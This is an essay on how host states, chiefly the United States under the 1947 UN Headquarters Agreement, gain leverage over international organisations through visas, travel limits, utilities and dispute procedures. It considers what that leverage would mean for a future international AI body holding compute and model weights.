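# Host-country leverage over international organisations, and what it would mean for an international AI body

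## What a headquarters agreement is and what the host state keeps

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it has its seat. An international organisation here means a body that states create by treaty for a shared purpose, such as the United Nations (UN) or the Universal Postal Union. The state that houses it is called the host state, or the "host country" in UN documents. The agreement sets the legal status of the organisation's buildings, its staff and people visiting on its business, which limits what the host's police, courts and ministries may do to them.

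The organisation needs such limits because it has no land of its own. Pajuste, in *The Evolution of the Concept of Immunity of International Organisations*, traces the idea to nineteenth-century river commissions. Governments saw that if each member could apply its own laws to joint work at will, the work would fail and the host would gain an influence the other members would not accept. The European Commission of the Danube, which oversaw navigation on the river, worked partly on Romanian soil. The powers behind it provided in the 1878 Treaty of Berlin that it would act "in complete independence of the territorial authorities".

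The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, borrowed the law of embassies and gave League officials "diplomatic" privileges, but the law was a poor fit. Pajuste, citing the lawyer C. Wilfred Jenks, notes that a government that mistreats a foreign ambassador has to expect the same treatment for its own ambassador abroad, while an organisation has no capital in which to retaliate. This matters a good deal for host leverage, because the organisation has to rely on the treaty text and on other member states caring enough to press the host.

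The UN Charter's drafters dropped the word "diplomatic" from its provision on privileges and immunities. Article 105 gives the organisation, in each member's territory, "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfillment of its purposes". Immunity here means exemption from a state's courts, or from enforcement measures such as seizure. The principle that an organisation gets only the protection its work requires is called functional necessity. According to Pajuste, the commission that prepared the UN's opening wanted the UN to request only what was "really necessary", since excessive protection would harm both the organisation and the countries granting it.

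An organisation can invoke functional necessity to claim whatever its work needs, and a host can invoke it to refuse everything else, but Article 105 contains no test for telling the two apart. *The legal position of intergovernmental organizations* uses an organisation's "official activities" as the measure, which leaves room to dispute which activities are official. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Transformation of International Organizations Law* describes functionalism as the dominant theory in the field but under-theorised. The difficulty remains. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, reports that a committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, drafted a guideline tying immunity to "independent and effective" functioning. One concern in the committee was that readers might take this to protect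 only immunities that serve official functions. The members also disagreed on whether states "should" or "shall" respect immunity, and settled on "is to be respected".

### The layers of law

Four kinds of law bear on an organisation's seat. The first is the founding treaty, which for the UN is the Charter. The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations, in its *Recommendation on Privileges and Immunities* (1945), took the view that Article 105 applied from the day the Charter came into force, before anyone had written a more detailed convention. The UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, also treated the article as a source of duties in itself in an advisory opinion, a legal opinion given to a UN body, in October 2025. It found by ten votes to one that Article 105 obliges Israel to ensure full respect for the UN's privileges and immunities in the occupied Palestinian territory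 (ICJ, 2025). Advisory opinions are not binding, but they are authoritative interpretations of the law, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

Article 105 is one general sentence, and the second layer supplies the detail. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), or General Convention, binds every state that has joined it, host or not. Among other things, it gives the UN immunity from legal process, forbids censorship of its official communications and lifts import and export restrictions on goods for its official use. A parallel convention of 1947 covers the specialised agencies, the separate organisations linked to the UN. The UN General Assembly recommended that the founders of any later agency leave detailed immunities out of its constitution and instead add an annex to the 1947 convention. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and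 Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that governments have also used the two conventions as models when inviting new organisations to settle. The founders of an AI organisation would therefore have models to work from, though both date from the 1940s.

The headquarters agreement is the third layer, and it covers what only a host can provide or obstruct, such as policing the street outside the headquarters. It is in one respect the oldest layer, because organisations and their hosts often settled immunities between themselves before general conventions existed, as Petrovic (2009) points out in *Privileges and Immunities of UN Specialized Agencies in field activity*.

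The host's own statutes come last. The United States passed its International Organizations Immunities Act in 1945. The Act's central rule gives organisations the same immunity from suit "as is enjoyed by foreign governments", as quoted in a 2025 report for the United Nations by August Reinisch, the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject. A legislature can amend a statute without asking the organisation, which it cannot do with a treaty, and a local judge is likely to consult the statute first.

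Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting obligations under other international agreements. Section 26 of the headquarters agreement between the United Nations and the United States (United Nations, 1947; hereafter "the 1947 Agreement") governs conflicts between that agreement and the General Convention. Both apply wherever possible and neither narrows the other, but the 1947 Agreement prevails in a case of "absolute conflict". A concession that the UN makes to its host can therefore override a protection that every other member has granted, so a host that wants more freedom to act has most to gain in the bilateral negotiation.

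In *Agreement between the United Nations and the United States of America* (Beckett, 1947), the General Assembly sub-committee that examined the text called section 26 the most complicated question before it. The 1947 Agreement refers to the General Convention "as acceded to by the United States", but the United States had not acceded. Letters shown to the sub-committee suggested that the United States would refuse American UN staff the exemptions from income tax and national service, and would give little weight to the laissez-passer, the UN's own travel document. The sub-committee still recommended approval, but added that any further reservations would entitle the UN to reopen the matter. The United States did not join the General Convention until 1970, so for more than twenty years the UN in New York relied on the Charter, the 1947 Agreement and American statute.

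### How the 1947 Agreement divides authority

The UN's members deliberately chose to put its headquarters inside a great power. According to the UN's *Yearbook*, opponents in the December 1945 debate feared that a major power would gain influence and prestige from hosting the headquarters. Supporters replied that such balance-of-power thinking was out of place in a system of collective security, and that an American site would help to keep the American public behind the organisation. A proposal to choose Europe failed narrowly, by 25 votes to 23 with two abstentions, and the United States then won by 30 to 14.

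The headquarters district, as the 1947 Agreement calls it, is a strip of Manhattan between First Avenue and the riverside highway, from 42nd to 48th Street. The UN owns the land, but it remains part of the United States. Section 7 puts the district under the UN's "control and authority". It also provides that federal, state and local law apply there, and that American courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the 1947 Agreement or the General Convention provides otherwise. A theft in a UN corridor is therefore a crime under New York law.

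Section 8 gives the UN a way to displace that default. The UN may make regulations for the district where its functions require them, and American law does not apply there to the extent that it conflicts with them. If the UN and the United States disagree about whether a regulation is valid or whether a law conflicts with it, the regulation stands until they settle the dispute. This makes the rule strong, because delay usually benefits the host state but here benefits the organisation. The power applies only within the district, however, and leaves reasonable fire-protection rules in place. It also does not let the UN create criminal law. Under section 10, the UN can expel people who break its regulations, but only American law can provide for other penalties or for detention.

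The treaty leaves many of its promises to "the appropriate American authorities", which may mean New York City or New York State. Section 25 makes the federal government ultimately responsible for fulfilling all of them. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009), a study of The Hague, explains the general principle that a country is responsible for its cities because they are not subjects of international law and cannot conclude treaties. The UN can therefore complain to the State Department about a city police officer, and the department cannot dismiss the complaint as a municipal matter.

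Section 27 requires interpreters to read the whole agreement in the light of its primary purpose, which is to enable the UN "fully and efficiently to discharge its responsibilities and fulfill its purposes". This rule favours the UN where a clause is vague, but it cannot be used to add a clause that the negotiators left out.

### The powers that remain

Even with all this in force, the host state keeps a great deal of control. The table lists the main promises in the two treaties alongside what they leave to the United States.

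| Power | What the United States accepted | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Not to use immigration law to obstruct delegates, officials and invited visitors | The issuing of visas, and control over everyone else |
| Physical access | No official entry without the UN's consent; police protection at the boundary | Every road, bridge and airport that leads to the district |
| Utilities | Supply on equitable terms, with the priority of essential federal agencies | The power lines, the water mains and the authority over them |
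| Courts and statutes | Immunity for the UN; priority for valid UN regulations | The default law, and the judges who first decide how far immunity reaches |
| Movement of goods | No import or export bans on articles for the UN's official use | Customs posts, and control over all other property |
| Leaving | No removal of the seat unless the UN so decides | A say over any sale of the land, and a claim to it if the UN goes |

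The promise of utilities in section 17 is limited. American authorities undertake to use "the powers which they possess" to see that the district gets services such as electricity, water, telephone and snow removal. If a private company supplies the electricity and officials have no authority to direct it, they are not obliged to ensure supply. In a shortage, the UN has the same priority as essential federal agencies, but its supply is not guaranteed.

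Two treaties together govern the entry of the UN's goods. Under section 13 of the 1947 Agreement, the United States keeps "full control and authority over the entry of persons or property", subject to that section and to the General Convention. The General Convention exempts articles that the UN imports or exports for its official use. A customs service that doubts whether a shipment is for official use could still hold it while lawyers discuss the question. The exemption also does not oblige any company to sell to the UN.

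Reinisch describes a dispute over rented office space involving the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a specialised agency with its headquarters in Rome. The FAO believed it was immune, but Italy's highest civil court ruled that it was not. The court treated the lease as a commercial activity and relied on the Italian constitution's guarantee of access to a judge.

The United States cannot evict the UN under the treaty. The UN may not dispose of its land in the district without American consent, but if the United States refuses, it has to buy the land. If the seat moves away, either side can require the transfer of the property to the United States, at fair value if they cannot agree on a price. Once the seat leaves American territory, the agreement lapses, except for the provisions for an orderly winding up. The UN would be paid for its buildings, but it would still have to find another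 host, negotiate another agreement and move thousands of people, and both sides know this when they argue about smaller matters.

A host can turn these powers into leverage in two ways. It can break the treaty, for instance by sending police into the district without consent. Such a breach is visible, other governments can name it, and the UN can take it to arbitration under section 21. Or the host can stay within the treaty and use the discretion it allows. Many clauses leave room for judgement, such as those requiring visas "as promptly as possible", "due diligence" in policing and supply on "equitable terms". Others have no effect until the host agrees. Junior staff of a member state's mission get diplomatic status only if the United States consents. This troubled Argentina in 1947 until the sub-committee recorded that the clause should be read liberally. The UN can add land or buildings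 to the district only by a supplemental agreement, which the United States may decline to sign.

Leverage of the second kind is harder to contest. A week's delay is rarely a violation, and people can disagree about when a series of delays becomes one. Section 27 helps, because a host that used its discretion to stop the UN working would defeat the treaty's stated purpose. A tribunal could rule that the host had done this, but probably long after the meeting affected by the delay. The people who approved the text also did not always expect the host to use the powers they left it. Beckett's sub-committee accepted the American right to require UN officials and delegates to leave the country for abuses outside their duties because it thought such cases would arise "very rarely, if ever".

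How much this would matter to an international AI body depends on what the body does. A body that meets, commissions studies and publishes reports would need visas, meeting rooms, secure correspondence and immunity for its staff from local courts. These are roughly the needs that the drafters of the 1940s had in mind. The host could hinder such a body mainly by obstructing the people involved in its work, but the body could meet in another country or online and keep copies of its papers elsewhere.

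The other kind would hold compute and model weights. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. For such a body, the important rows of the table are those on utilities and goods. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a town, and its operators have to keep importing new chips as the old ones fail or become outdated. The host would have to sign before the agreement covered a site outside the original district. If the body moved to another country, it could take its staff and the weights but not the building. Anyone who gained entry for an hour might also copy the weights, and an arbitral award two years later would not bring the copy back.

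## Visas and travel limits at UN Headquarters

Almost everyone who comes from abroad to a UN meeting in New York arrives through a US-controlled airport. The UN has the exclusive right to decide who enters the headquarters district, but its invitation is of little use to a delegate without a visa. Sections 11 to 13 of the 1947 Agreement deal with this problem, and governments on poor terms with the United States have complained for years about how the US applies them.

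### What the three sections promise

Section 11 of the United Nations treaty with the United States bars federal, state and local authorities from imposing "any impediments to transit to or from the headquarters district" on five groups of people. The first group is representatives of member states and officials of the UN and its specialised agencies, along with the families of both. The other four are experts on missions for the UN, journalists the UN has accredited after consulting the United States, representatives of recognised non-governmental organisations, and anyone else the UN invites on official business.

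The last group, people invited by the UN, includes Palestinian officials, who depend on an invitation because Palestine is an observer state and not a member. It would also include a scientist whom a UN panel asks to give evidence. It does not include speakers at the private conferences held around the General Assembly each September, whom the United States can refuse under its ordinary immigration law.

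Under section 12, these privileges apply "irrespective of the relations existing between the Governments" of the people concerned and the United States. A delegate from a country at war with the United States therefore has the same claim to enter as one from Canada.

Under section 13, the United States may not apply its rules on the entry of foreigners in a way that interferes with the promises in section 11. Where it requires visas, it must grant them free of charge and "as promptly as possible". Section 13(c) allows it to ask for reasonable evidence that an applicant belongs to one of the five groups and to apply reasonable quarantine and health rules, but does not list a security check.

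Under Section 13(d), the United States keeps full control over entry except "as provided above in this section and in the General Convention". It may still require a visa, decide how many entries the visa allows, choose the consulate that handles it and decide how many officers work there. The treaty sets no deadline for a decision, and it does not require a consulate to give reasons or even to tell the applicant that a visa has been refused.

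### Refusal, silence and slow renewal

An outright refusal is the easiest case to identify, because there is a decision that someone can call a breach, but often there is no decision. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (2023) records a year of complaints to the Host Country Committee, the General Assembly body that hears grievances about the United States as host. Venezuela's delegate told the committee that the country's minister for women had missed a session of the Commission on the Status of Women because no visa arrived, although the application was complete and on time. Russia's delegate said that Igor Barinov, the head of the Russian delegation to a forum on indigenous issues, received his visa after the meeting had started. He arrived for the second week, when he could no longer take the floor and the other heads of delegation had gone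 home.

American officials say such waits occur because some applications need "administrative processing" while a consular officer looks for more information. This may well be true in a given case, but an outsider cannot tell routine processing from a delay meant as a refusal, and the applicant has no decision to appeal until the meeting is over.

Single-entry visas restrict diplomats even after they reach New York, because anyone who leaves the United States needs a new visa to return. Iran's delegate called single-entry visas and the long wait for re-entry the greatest obstacles the mission faced, especially when someone had to travel home in an emergency. There is no American embassy in Iran, so Iranian officials collect their visas in Vienna. One had spent almost four days there after an interview to attend a one-week meeting. During 2023 the consulate in Vienna sped up the process by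 ending routine interviews of Iranian applicants for UN visas, so the United States could evidently have removed part of the delay earlier.

Slow visa renewals can keep mission staff from travelling home. In March 2023, according to Russia's delegate, 37 members of the Russian mission and 49 of their relatives were waiting for renewals, with an average wait of nearly five months. By June, 36 members and 59 relatives were waiting, 15 of them for more than a year. They could not go home, even for urgent family reasons, without risking their posts. Almost 50 newly appointed staff were also waiting to enter the country. One three-person unit in the mission had lacked a member for almost two years because the first appointee never received a visa and the replacement was still waiting for one.

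The United States replied that people already in New York kept their diplomatic status and could do their jobs, so consulates gave priority to visas for meetings. That reply addresses the complaint about work, but not the one about families. It also does not help the Russian nationals who had won posts in the UN Secretariat and, according to their government, had waited years to take them up. An employee is much harder to replace than a missed speech, which an organisation can replace with a written statement. If an international AI body recruited engineers from rival powers, its host could do more damage by delaying staff visas than by refusing a visa to a minister.

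These figures come from the governments concerned, and the committee did not check them. The United States disputed much of this. Its representative blamed Russia for using diplomatic visas as cover for espionage, sending more applications than any other country, limiting the staff of the American embassy in Moscow and naming people whom the United States had already refused. Russia's delegate called the espionage charge unsupported and said there was no limit on the embassy's consular staff. Some complaints were weak. Venezuela and Nicaragua both protested about visas at one meeting for which the United States had no record of any application from their nationals. In another case, the United States was ready to issue visas to two Russians a couple of days after a meeting had begun, but nobody collected them and Russia withdrew the applications.

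The host can also act against people it has admitted. Section 13(b) bars it from making them leave for anything they do in their official capacity. If they abuse their residence through activities outside that capacity, ordinary immigration law applies again, subject to three conditions. The Secretary of State must approve the proceedings after consulting the member state or the Secretary-General. The state or the UN may appear on the person's behalf. Those with diplomatic status can be made to leave only under the US procedure for ambassadors' staff.

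The drafters expected such cases to be very rare, but other hosts have since used similar clauses. Austria expelled two Russian diplomats accredited to the UN in Vienna in February 2023. The UN Secretariat asked for an explanation and understood that Austria had consulted Russia first, as Austria's headquarters agreement requires. The weakness of such a clause is that the host decides which activities count as official. A diplomat who gathers information about the host's policies may be doing ordinary diplomatic work or spying, and the evidence is usually secret.

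### Travel limits

Some diplomats in New York need American consent to travel more than 25 miles from Columbus Circle, in Manhattan. Staff at the Russian mission used to have to give only notice of longer trips. The Russian delegate said that in December 2022 the United States began to require permission and then refused every request. It also extended the rule to senior diplomats and to Russian citizens on the UN's own staff. Cuban diplomats had a tighter limit from September 2019 until 2023, when they returned to the 25-mile limit. Iran's mission was at one time limited to a three-mile radius.

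The United States holds that the treaty protects only transit to and from the district. The text supports this for visiting delegates. Section 11 covers only transit, and section 13(e) provides for talks on registering people whose visas are valid only for the district and "its immediate vicinity". A delegate in New York for a week of meetings therefore has no treaty right to visit Chicago.

Resident diplomats have a better argument. Section 15 gives them the same privileges as diplomats accredited to the United States, whether they live inside or outside the district, "subject to corresponding conditions and obligations". Diplomatic law generally allows accredited envoys to move freely, except in zones that a state closes for security. The United States could answer that it limits some embassies too, but states usually restrict embassies in retaliation for restrictions on their own. The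 UN had no part in how Moscow or Havana treated American diplomats, and the European Union's representative recalled in a 2022 debate that the Host Country Committee has long rejected reciprocity as a basis for treating missions to the UN.

US law also lets the Secretary of State add areas to the UN headquarters district, though only for the purposes of one provision. That provision, on UN employees in the US Code (2019), defines the district as the area agreed with the UN, plus "such other areas as the Secretary of State may approve". Under the treaty, only a supplemental agreement can extend the district.

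### The security reservation

The individual cases reflect an old disagreement about whether the United States may refuse entry on security grounds at all. In August 1947, Congress passed a joint resolution authorising the president to bring the 1947 Agreement into force. Under section 6 of the resolution, nothing in the agreement diminishes "the right of the United States to safeguard its own security" or its right "completely to control the entrance of aliens" into any American territory "other than the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity" and the areas people need to cross to get there.

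The United States reads this sentence to mean that the exception for the district limits only its general control of immigration, while its right to safeguard security applies everywhere. The UN reads the exception as limiting both powers, which would mean that Congress kept them in full over the rest of the country but gave them up for people on their way to the UN.

The dispute became serious in 1953, when the United States claimed that it could keep individuals from reaching the district on security grounds. Stavropoulos (1953), the head of the UN's legal department, set out the UN's position in *Status of Headquarters*, a memorandum to Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who was about to meet President Eisenhower. Stavropoulos denied that the United States had ever made a reservation. The committee reports in both houses of Congress showed that Congress did not intend to interfere with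 transit to the headquarters, even where this conflicted with immigration law. When the General Assembly approved the treaty, the American representative had indicated that no reservation was involved. For the first several years, American delegates had said that their government "never questioned" the right of access.

The memorandum also argued that if the United States could set aside section 11 whenever it saw a security reason, it could set aside every other immunity of the headquarters in the same way. Stavropoulos proposed that the United States instead use powers it already had under the treaty, by issuing visas valid only for the district and its surroundings and deporting people who abused their stay. The UN would help arrange the restricted visas.

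The UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, took the same position in November 1988, after the United States had refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). His opinion affirmed an "unrestricted right" of the people listed in section 11 to enter the United States on their way to the district. Singapore and the European Union, neither of them an adversary of the United States, were still using the phrase in a November 2022 debate in the Assembly's legal committee, according to the UN's summary, *Speakers Question Host Country’s Political Biases in Discharging Duties*.

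The UN has the stronger case on the wording of the treaty. Section 13(c) lists two checks that the United States may make on entry, and an unwritten security check would be far more important than either. When the negotiators wanted the host to have a say over whom the UN brings in, as with journalists, they wrote that into the treaty, and even then the host only has to be consulted. An unwritten security check would also deprive Section 12, which guarantees access regardless of relations between governments, of most of its effect, because governments tend to see security threats in the citizens of states they are quarrelling with.

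The United States can point to section 28, under which the agreement came into effect through an exchange of notes by an American officer "duly authorized pursuant to appropriate action of the Congress". The UN therefore knew that American consent depended on Congress, and the joint resolution was public by the time the Assembly approved the treaty in October 1947. This argument is serious, but there are two objections to it. A state may not use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Also, a reservation to a two-party agreement is in effect a new offer that the other side has to accept. If the American representative did tell the Assembly that there was no reservation, it is hard to see how the Assembly could have accepted one.

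"Unrestricted" nevertheless overstates the UN's position, because the treaty lets the host require visas and verify applicants' identities. But the treaty gives the host no way to keep out someone it has good reason to regard as a spy. The host can only watch that person and expel them after they arrive. An American official could reasonably object that the harm may be done by then. The drafters accepted that risk, and a host that finds it intolerable would have to renegotiate the treaty.

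Stavropoulos had no doubt that the UN would win before an arbitral tribunal, but the UN did not take the case to one, and the two readings have coexisted since. This favours the host in practice, because an American consulate can act on its government's view while the UN can only state its disagreement.

### Refusals from Arafat to the present

Arafat had spoken to the General Assembly in New York in 1974. In November 1988 the State Department refused him a visa for a second visit, citing the PLO's involvement in terrorism and the security language of the joint resolution. It objected to attacks elsewhere, not to anything it expected Arafat to do in New York. The Assembly voted 151 to 2, with one abstention, to deplore the decision, but the United States did not change it. The Assembly then voted 154 to 2, again with one abstention, to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat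 spoke on 13 December.

The visa refusal did not stop Arafat from addressing the Assembly. The next day he renounced terrorism in terms acceptable to the United States, which then opened talks with the PLO. But delegates had to cross the Atlantic to hear one speaker, and the Assembly relocated only one agenda item. It has not relocated for any of the several later refusals.

In 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian representatives, including President Mahmoud Abbas, before the General Assembly's eightieth session opened. *UNGA Resolution A/RES/80/1* (2025), adopted on 19 September by 145 votes to 5 with 6 abstentions, regretted the decision and allowed Abbas to speak by recorded video. It described the Palestinian representatives as covered by section 11 of the Headquarters Agreement but did not send the question to arbitration.

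The following May, China held a debate on the UN Charter during its month as president of the Security Council. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, was to speak, but the United States did not issue him a visa. *US denies senior Russian diplomat visa for China-led UN Security Council meeting* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called this a breach of the 1947 Agreement and a snub to China. Russia was still represented, because Nebenzya was in the chamber. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was also absent, "due to visa issues" according to the Iranian foreign ministry, and missed a meeting with the Secretary-General that afternoon. PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* treats this as a second denial, but the UN's deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, did not know why Araghchi was absent. When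 asked whether refusals were becoming more common, Haq said his impression was that such questions came up "slightly more frequently" than before.

PassBlue also reports that the United States threatened to withdraw the visas of Palestinian diplomats based at the UN unless their ambassador, Riyad Mansour, gave up his candidacy for vice-president of the General Assembly. Diplomats who lost their visas could not go home and come back, even though they would not have been ordered to leave. Standing for office in the Assembly is clearly an official activity for a UN diplomat, so the threat is hard to reconcile with section 13(b), whatever one thinks of the security reservation.

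In September 2026 the United States refused visas on a wider scale, again denying them to the Palestinian leadership. A source told AFP that Abbas was among those affected (*US again denies Palestinian leader Abbas visa to attend UN assembly*, 2026). The State Department said this was because the Palestinian Authority had pursued cases against Israel at the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court, and had paid stipends to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis (Associated Press, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*, 2026). The objection to cases at the International Court of Justice is remarkable from a host of the UN, because it is the UN's own court. The Palestinians' accredited diplomats in New York could still attend.

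The United States allowed Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, to come although the two countries were at war that year. Iranian state media reported that it had refused visas to some of his delegation, including members of the communications team. *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (Oduah, 2026) adds that the State Department barred the delegates it admitted from buying luxury goods. A president can give a speech without press officers, but it may reach fewer people. Section 11 does not distinguish between a head of state and the rest of the delegation, and, as Russia's delegate had argued in 2023, each member state decides for itself whom to send.

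If the reporting is right, the clearest case of the United States using a visa to bargain is that of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army. Psaledakis, Eltahir and colleagues (2026), in *US ties Sudanese army leader's UN visa to ceasefire plan, sources say*, cite Sudanese and other sources who linked the withheld visa to a ceasefire proposal that the United States backed and Sudan's government had resisted. An updated version from Reuters (2026) says the condition was that Burhan agree to a 90-day ceasefire. On 22 September a senior Sudanese source said that Burhan had postponed the trip but had not yet received official notice of a denial. According to Massoud (2026), in *Sudan’s Al Burhan not granted US visa to attend UN*, Sudan's ambassador asked the Secretary-General to intervene, and the UN Secretariat raised the matter with the American authorities. Burhan did not appear,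 and allAfrica's *The U.S. Draws a Line On Sudan* (2026) describes the outcome as a rejection.

Sections 11 to 13 provide no basis for this pressure, because they do not let the host demand concessions in return for entry. The security reservation provides none either. Even on the American reading, it covers the safety of the United States, which has little to do with whether a Sudanese general accepts a truce or whether Palestinian officials bring a case in The Hague. Some readers will still think the pressure justified, since a ceasefire in Sudan would matter far more than a speech.

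Uganda's experience suggests that the problem had spread beyond the usual US adversaries. *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*, a newsletter article (Bociurkiw, 2026), reports that Uganda, which normally sends 30 to 50 officials to New York, came with five, including the vice-president, and that American consulates had turned down ministers and delegates from elsewhere in Africa. It also quotes an anonymous source who attributed a strong Colombian presence to easier visas since a president endorsed by Donald Trump took office in August. A year earlier, the United States had revoked the visa of the previous Colombian president, Gustavo Petro. One anonymous remark proves little, but section 12 is meant to prevent the pattern it describes, in which a delegation's access depends on its government's relations with Washington.

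### Why high issue rates settle so little

The United States defends its record with figures. In November 2022, its representative said it had issued the vast majority of visas for that autumn's General Assembly on time, including about 95 per cent of those that Russia requested. A year later, the figure for the Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government speak, was 99 per cent for all countries. Several delegations accepted this as progress, according to the United Nations' *Taking Up Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Welcome Host Country’s Progress Issuing Visas*. The UN's Legal Counsel had also noted a "certain reduction" in meetings with visa problems during 2023.

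There is no particular reason to doubt the numbers, but they give every application equal weight, and some applications matter more than others. Russia had nearly 200 applicants in 2022, so a rate of 95 per cent leaves about ten people without a visa on time. Their absence would be a nuisance if they were interpreters and security guards, but without its negotiators the delegation might be able to do little.

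In September 2023, the United States had issued 43 of the 44 visas Venezuela requested for the high-level week. The outstanding one appears to have been for a deputy foreign minister. The same month, Russia complained that Artur Lyukmanov, the head of its delegation, had received no visa for a round of negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. The United States replied that it had given visas to every applicant it had not previously refused. Both accounts could be true if Lyukmanov had been refused before.

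The share of visas issued also varies by meeting. Consulates make the greatest effort for high-level week in September, when journalists notice who is missing. The United Nations report also gives figures for less visible meetings. Russia received 14 of the 18 visas it sought for the forum on indigenous issues, or 78 per cent. Venezuela's delegate reported nine applications for several meetings in the spring of 2023, with three granted, one refused and five still pending. These samples are small, and the delegates had an interest in choosing bad ones, but they show that a figure for one week in September cannot stand for the whole year.

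A rate for meeting visas leaves out several kinds of obstruction. It excludes renewals for resident staff and officials whom a government does not nominate because it expects a refusal. It may also exclude applications that delegates withdraw because the meeting has started. The published figures predate the refusals of 2025 and 2026.

A low refusal rate is also consistent with the American account. If the United States refused only real intelligence officers, it would still issue nearly all visas and refuse a few Russians. Telling a narrow security policy from a narrow political one requires knowing who was refused and why, not just the rate. In 2026, the State Department gave political reasons for refusing the Palestinians.

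### What video participation restores

Resolution 80/1 allowed the Palestinian president to submit a recorded statement for the general debate, the series of speeches by national leaders each September. The UN would play the recording in the Assembly Hall and circulate the text as an official document. At the conference on a two-state solution, the Palestinians could speak by live video link or send a recording. At other high-level meetings during the session, they could send recordings if the host still kept their representatives out. Other governments therefore heard the Palestinian position in the president's own words, and it entered the record just as a speech in person would have.

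A minister who appears only by recording cannot respond to later speakers or join the private meetings that fill most of a minister's week in New York. In those meetings, governments trade support on resolutions and sometimes talk to states with which they have no formal relations. Nebenzya made this point about Araghchi in May 2026, arguing that the United States had wasted a chance to speak directly to an Iranian minister with whom it was negotiating through intermediaries. The loss is greater in technical negotiations. Someone drafting a cybercrime treaty needs to be in the room, or at least on a live connection, when the wording changes late in the evening.

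The host can also influence whether this remedy works. A representative "physically present in the Assembly Hall" had to introduce the recorded speech in the general debate, so the Palestinians needed at least one diplomat with the right to be in New York. The American threat against the resident Palestinian mission in 2026 concerned those diplomats. The resolution applied only to the eightieth session and disclaimed any precedent, so the Assembly would have to vote again for the next session and for any other delegation.

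The Palestinians had 145 votes. A less popular government might not win a majority, and there is no time for a vote if a delegate's visa still has not arrived on the morning of the flight. Most member states can more simply have their resident ambassador read the speech, as Russia did in the Security Council. Sudan planned to send its foreign minister in Burhan's place. In such cases the state is still represented, but the host has influenced who represents it.

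## The Host Country Committee and the arbitration clause

A government that believes the United States has broken the 1947 Agreement cannot take the dispute to arbitration itself. It can complain to the Host Country Committee and hope that the Secretary-General will then invoke section 21, the treaty's arbitration clause. Governments have brought complaints to the Committee since 1971. The UN has formally invoked section 21 once, in January 1988, when an American statute threatened the PLO's office in New York.

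### How a complaint travels

The Committee has nineteen member states, including the United States, Russia, China and Cuba. Any other delegation may attend as an observer, and Iran and Venezuela have done so to put their cases in person. Maria Michail, the Cypriot ambassador who chaired the Committee in 2025, describes it in *Statement by the Chair* (2025) as the only UN body with a mandate to consider problems under the 1947 Agreement. The Committee met six times that year and dealt with visas, travel limits, the security of missions, transport and banking.

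A complaint starts when a mission writes to the Committee or raises the matter at a meeting. The American representative answers, and other delegations comment. The Committee can only report to the Assembly and make recommendations to the Secretary-General. It cannot make a consulate open its files, so if American officials attribute a delay to administrative processing, members have no way to check.

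The Committee writes a report each autumn. The third chapter summarises what each side said, and the United States can do little to keep a complaint out of it. The host can do most to weaken the outcome in the fourth chapter, which contains the recommendations, because the Committee adopts the report by consensus and any member can hold it up by objecting. In 2025 a facilitator negotiated the fourth chapter for more than three weeks, missed the deadline and finished three days before the Committee adopted the report on 24 October. Where delegations could not agree to a proposal, the facilitator looked for a version "that could command broader support". Michail called the result the best achievable "in the present circumstances".

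Consensus also constrains the complainants' opponents, because Russia or Cuba can hold up a text that clears the United States. The Committee therefore tends to produce a text both sides can accept, in which it expresses concern about visas but also notes that the situation has improved.

In early November the report goes to the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, where any UN member can speak about it. In December the Assembly passes a resolution without a vote, which does not bind the United States. A delegate who missed a meeting in March because they had no visa may wait nine months for a resolution that mentions "several cases".

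The Assembly can work differently because it can pass resolutions by majority. In 2019 the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, decided to put forward a short resolution demanding that the host fulfil its responsibilities. Iran's delegate was still citing that decision in November 2022, according to the United Nations summary of that year's debate. A resolution that goes to a vote can be blunter, but it loses American agreement. That agreement is useful because a government that has joined a consensus expressing concern about its own visa decisions cannot easily dismiss the concern later as hostile propaganda.

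Two General Assembly resolutions of 2025 show how much it matters whether a text is put to a vote or negotiated by consensus. After the United States had kept out the Palestinian delegation, the Host Country Committee met on 12 September and heard the UN Legal Counsel's position. A week later the Assembly voted for a resolution that let Palestinian leaders take part by video and, as the United Nations published it, sought the "immediate reversal" of the American decision. The annual resolution on the host country, negotiated by consensus, was milder. News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on the UN's press service, describes a 2025 resolution, apparently this one, in which the Assembly expressed serious concern about several cases of denied, withheld or late visas and noted a relative fall in the percentage not issued.

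### What section 21 provides

Section 21 covers any dispute between the UN and the United States about the interpretation or application of the 1947 Agreement. The two sides must first try to settle it by negotiation or another method they both accept. If that fails, the dispute goes "for final decision" to three arbitrators. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses.

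While an arbitration is under way, either side may ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court on a legal question that has come up. Both sides must observe any interim decision of the tribunal until the opinion arrives, and the tribunal then gives its final decision, taking the opinion into account. The drafters needed an arrangement like this because only states can be parties to a contentious case before the Court, so the UN cannot sue the United States there.

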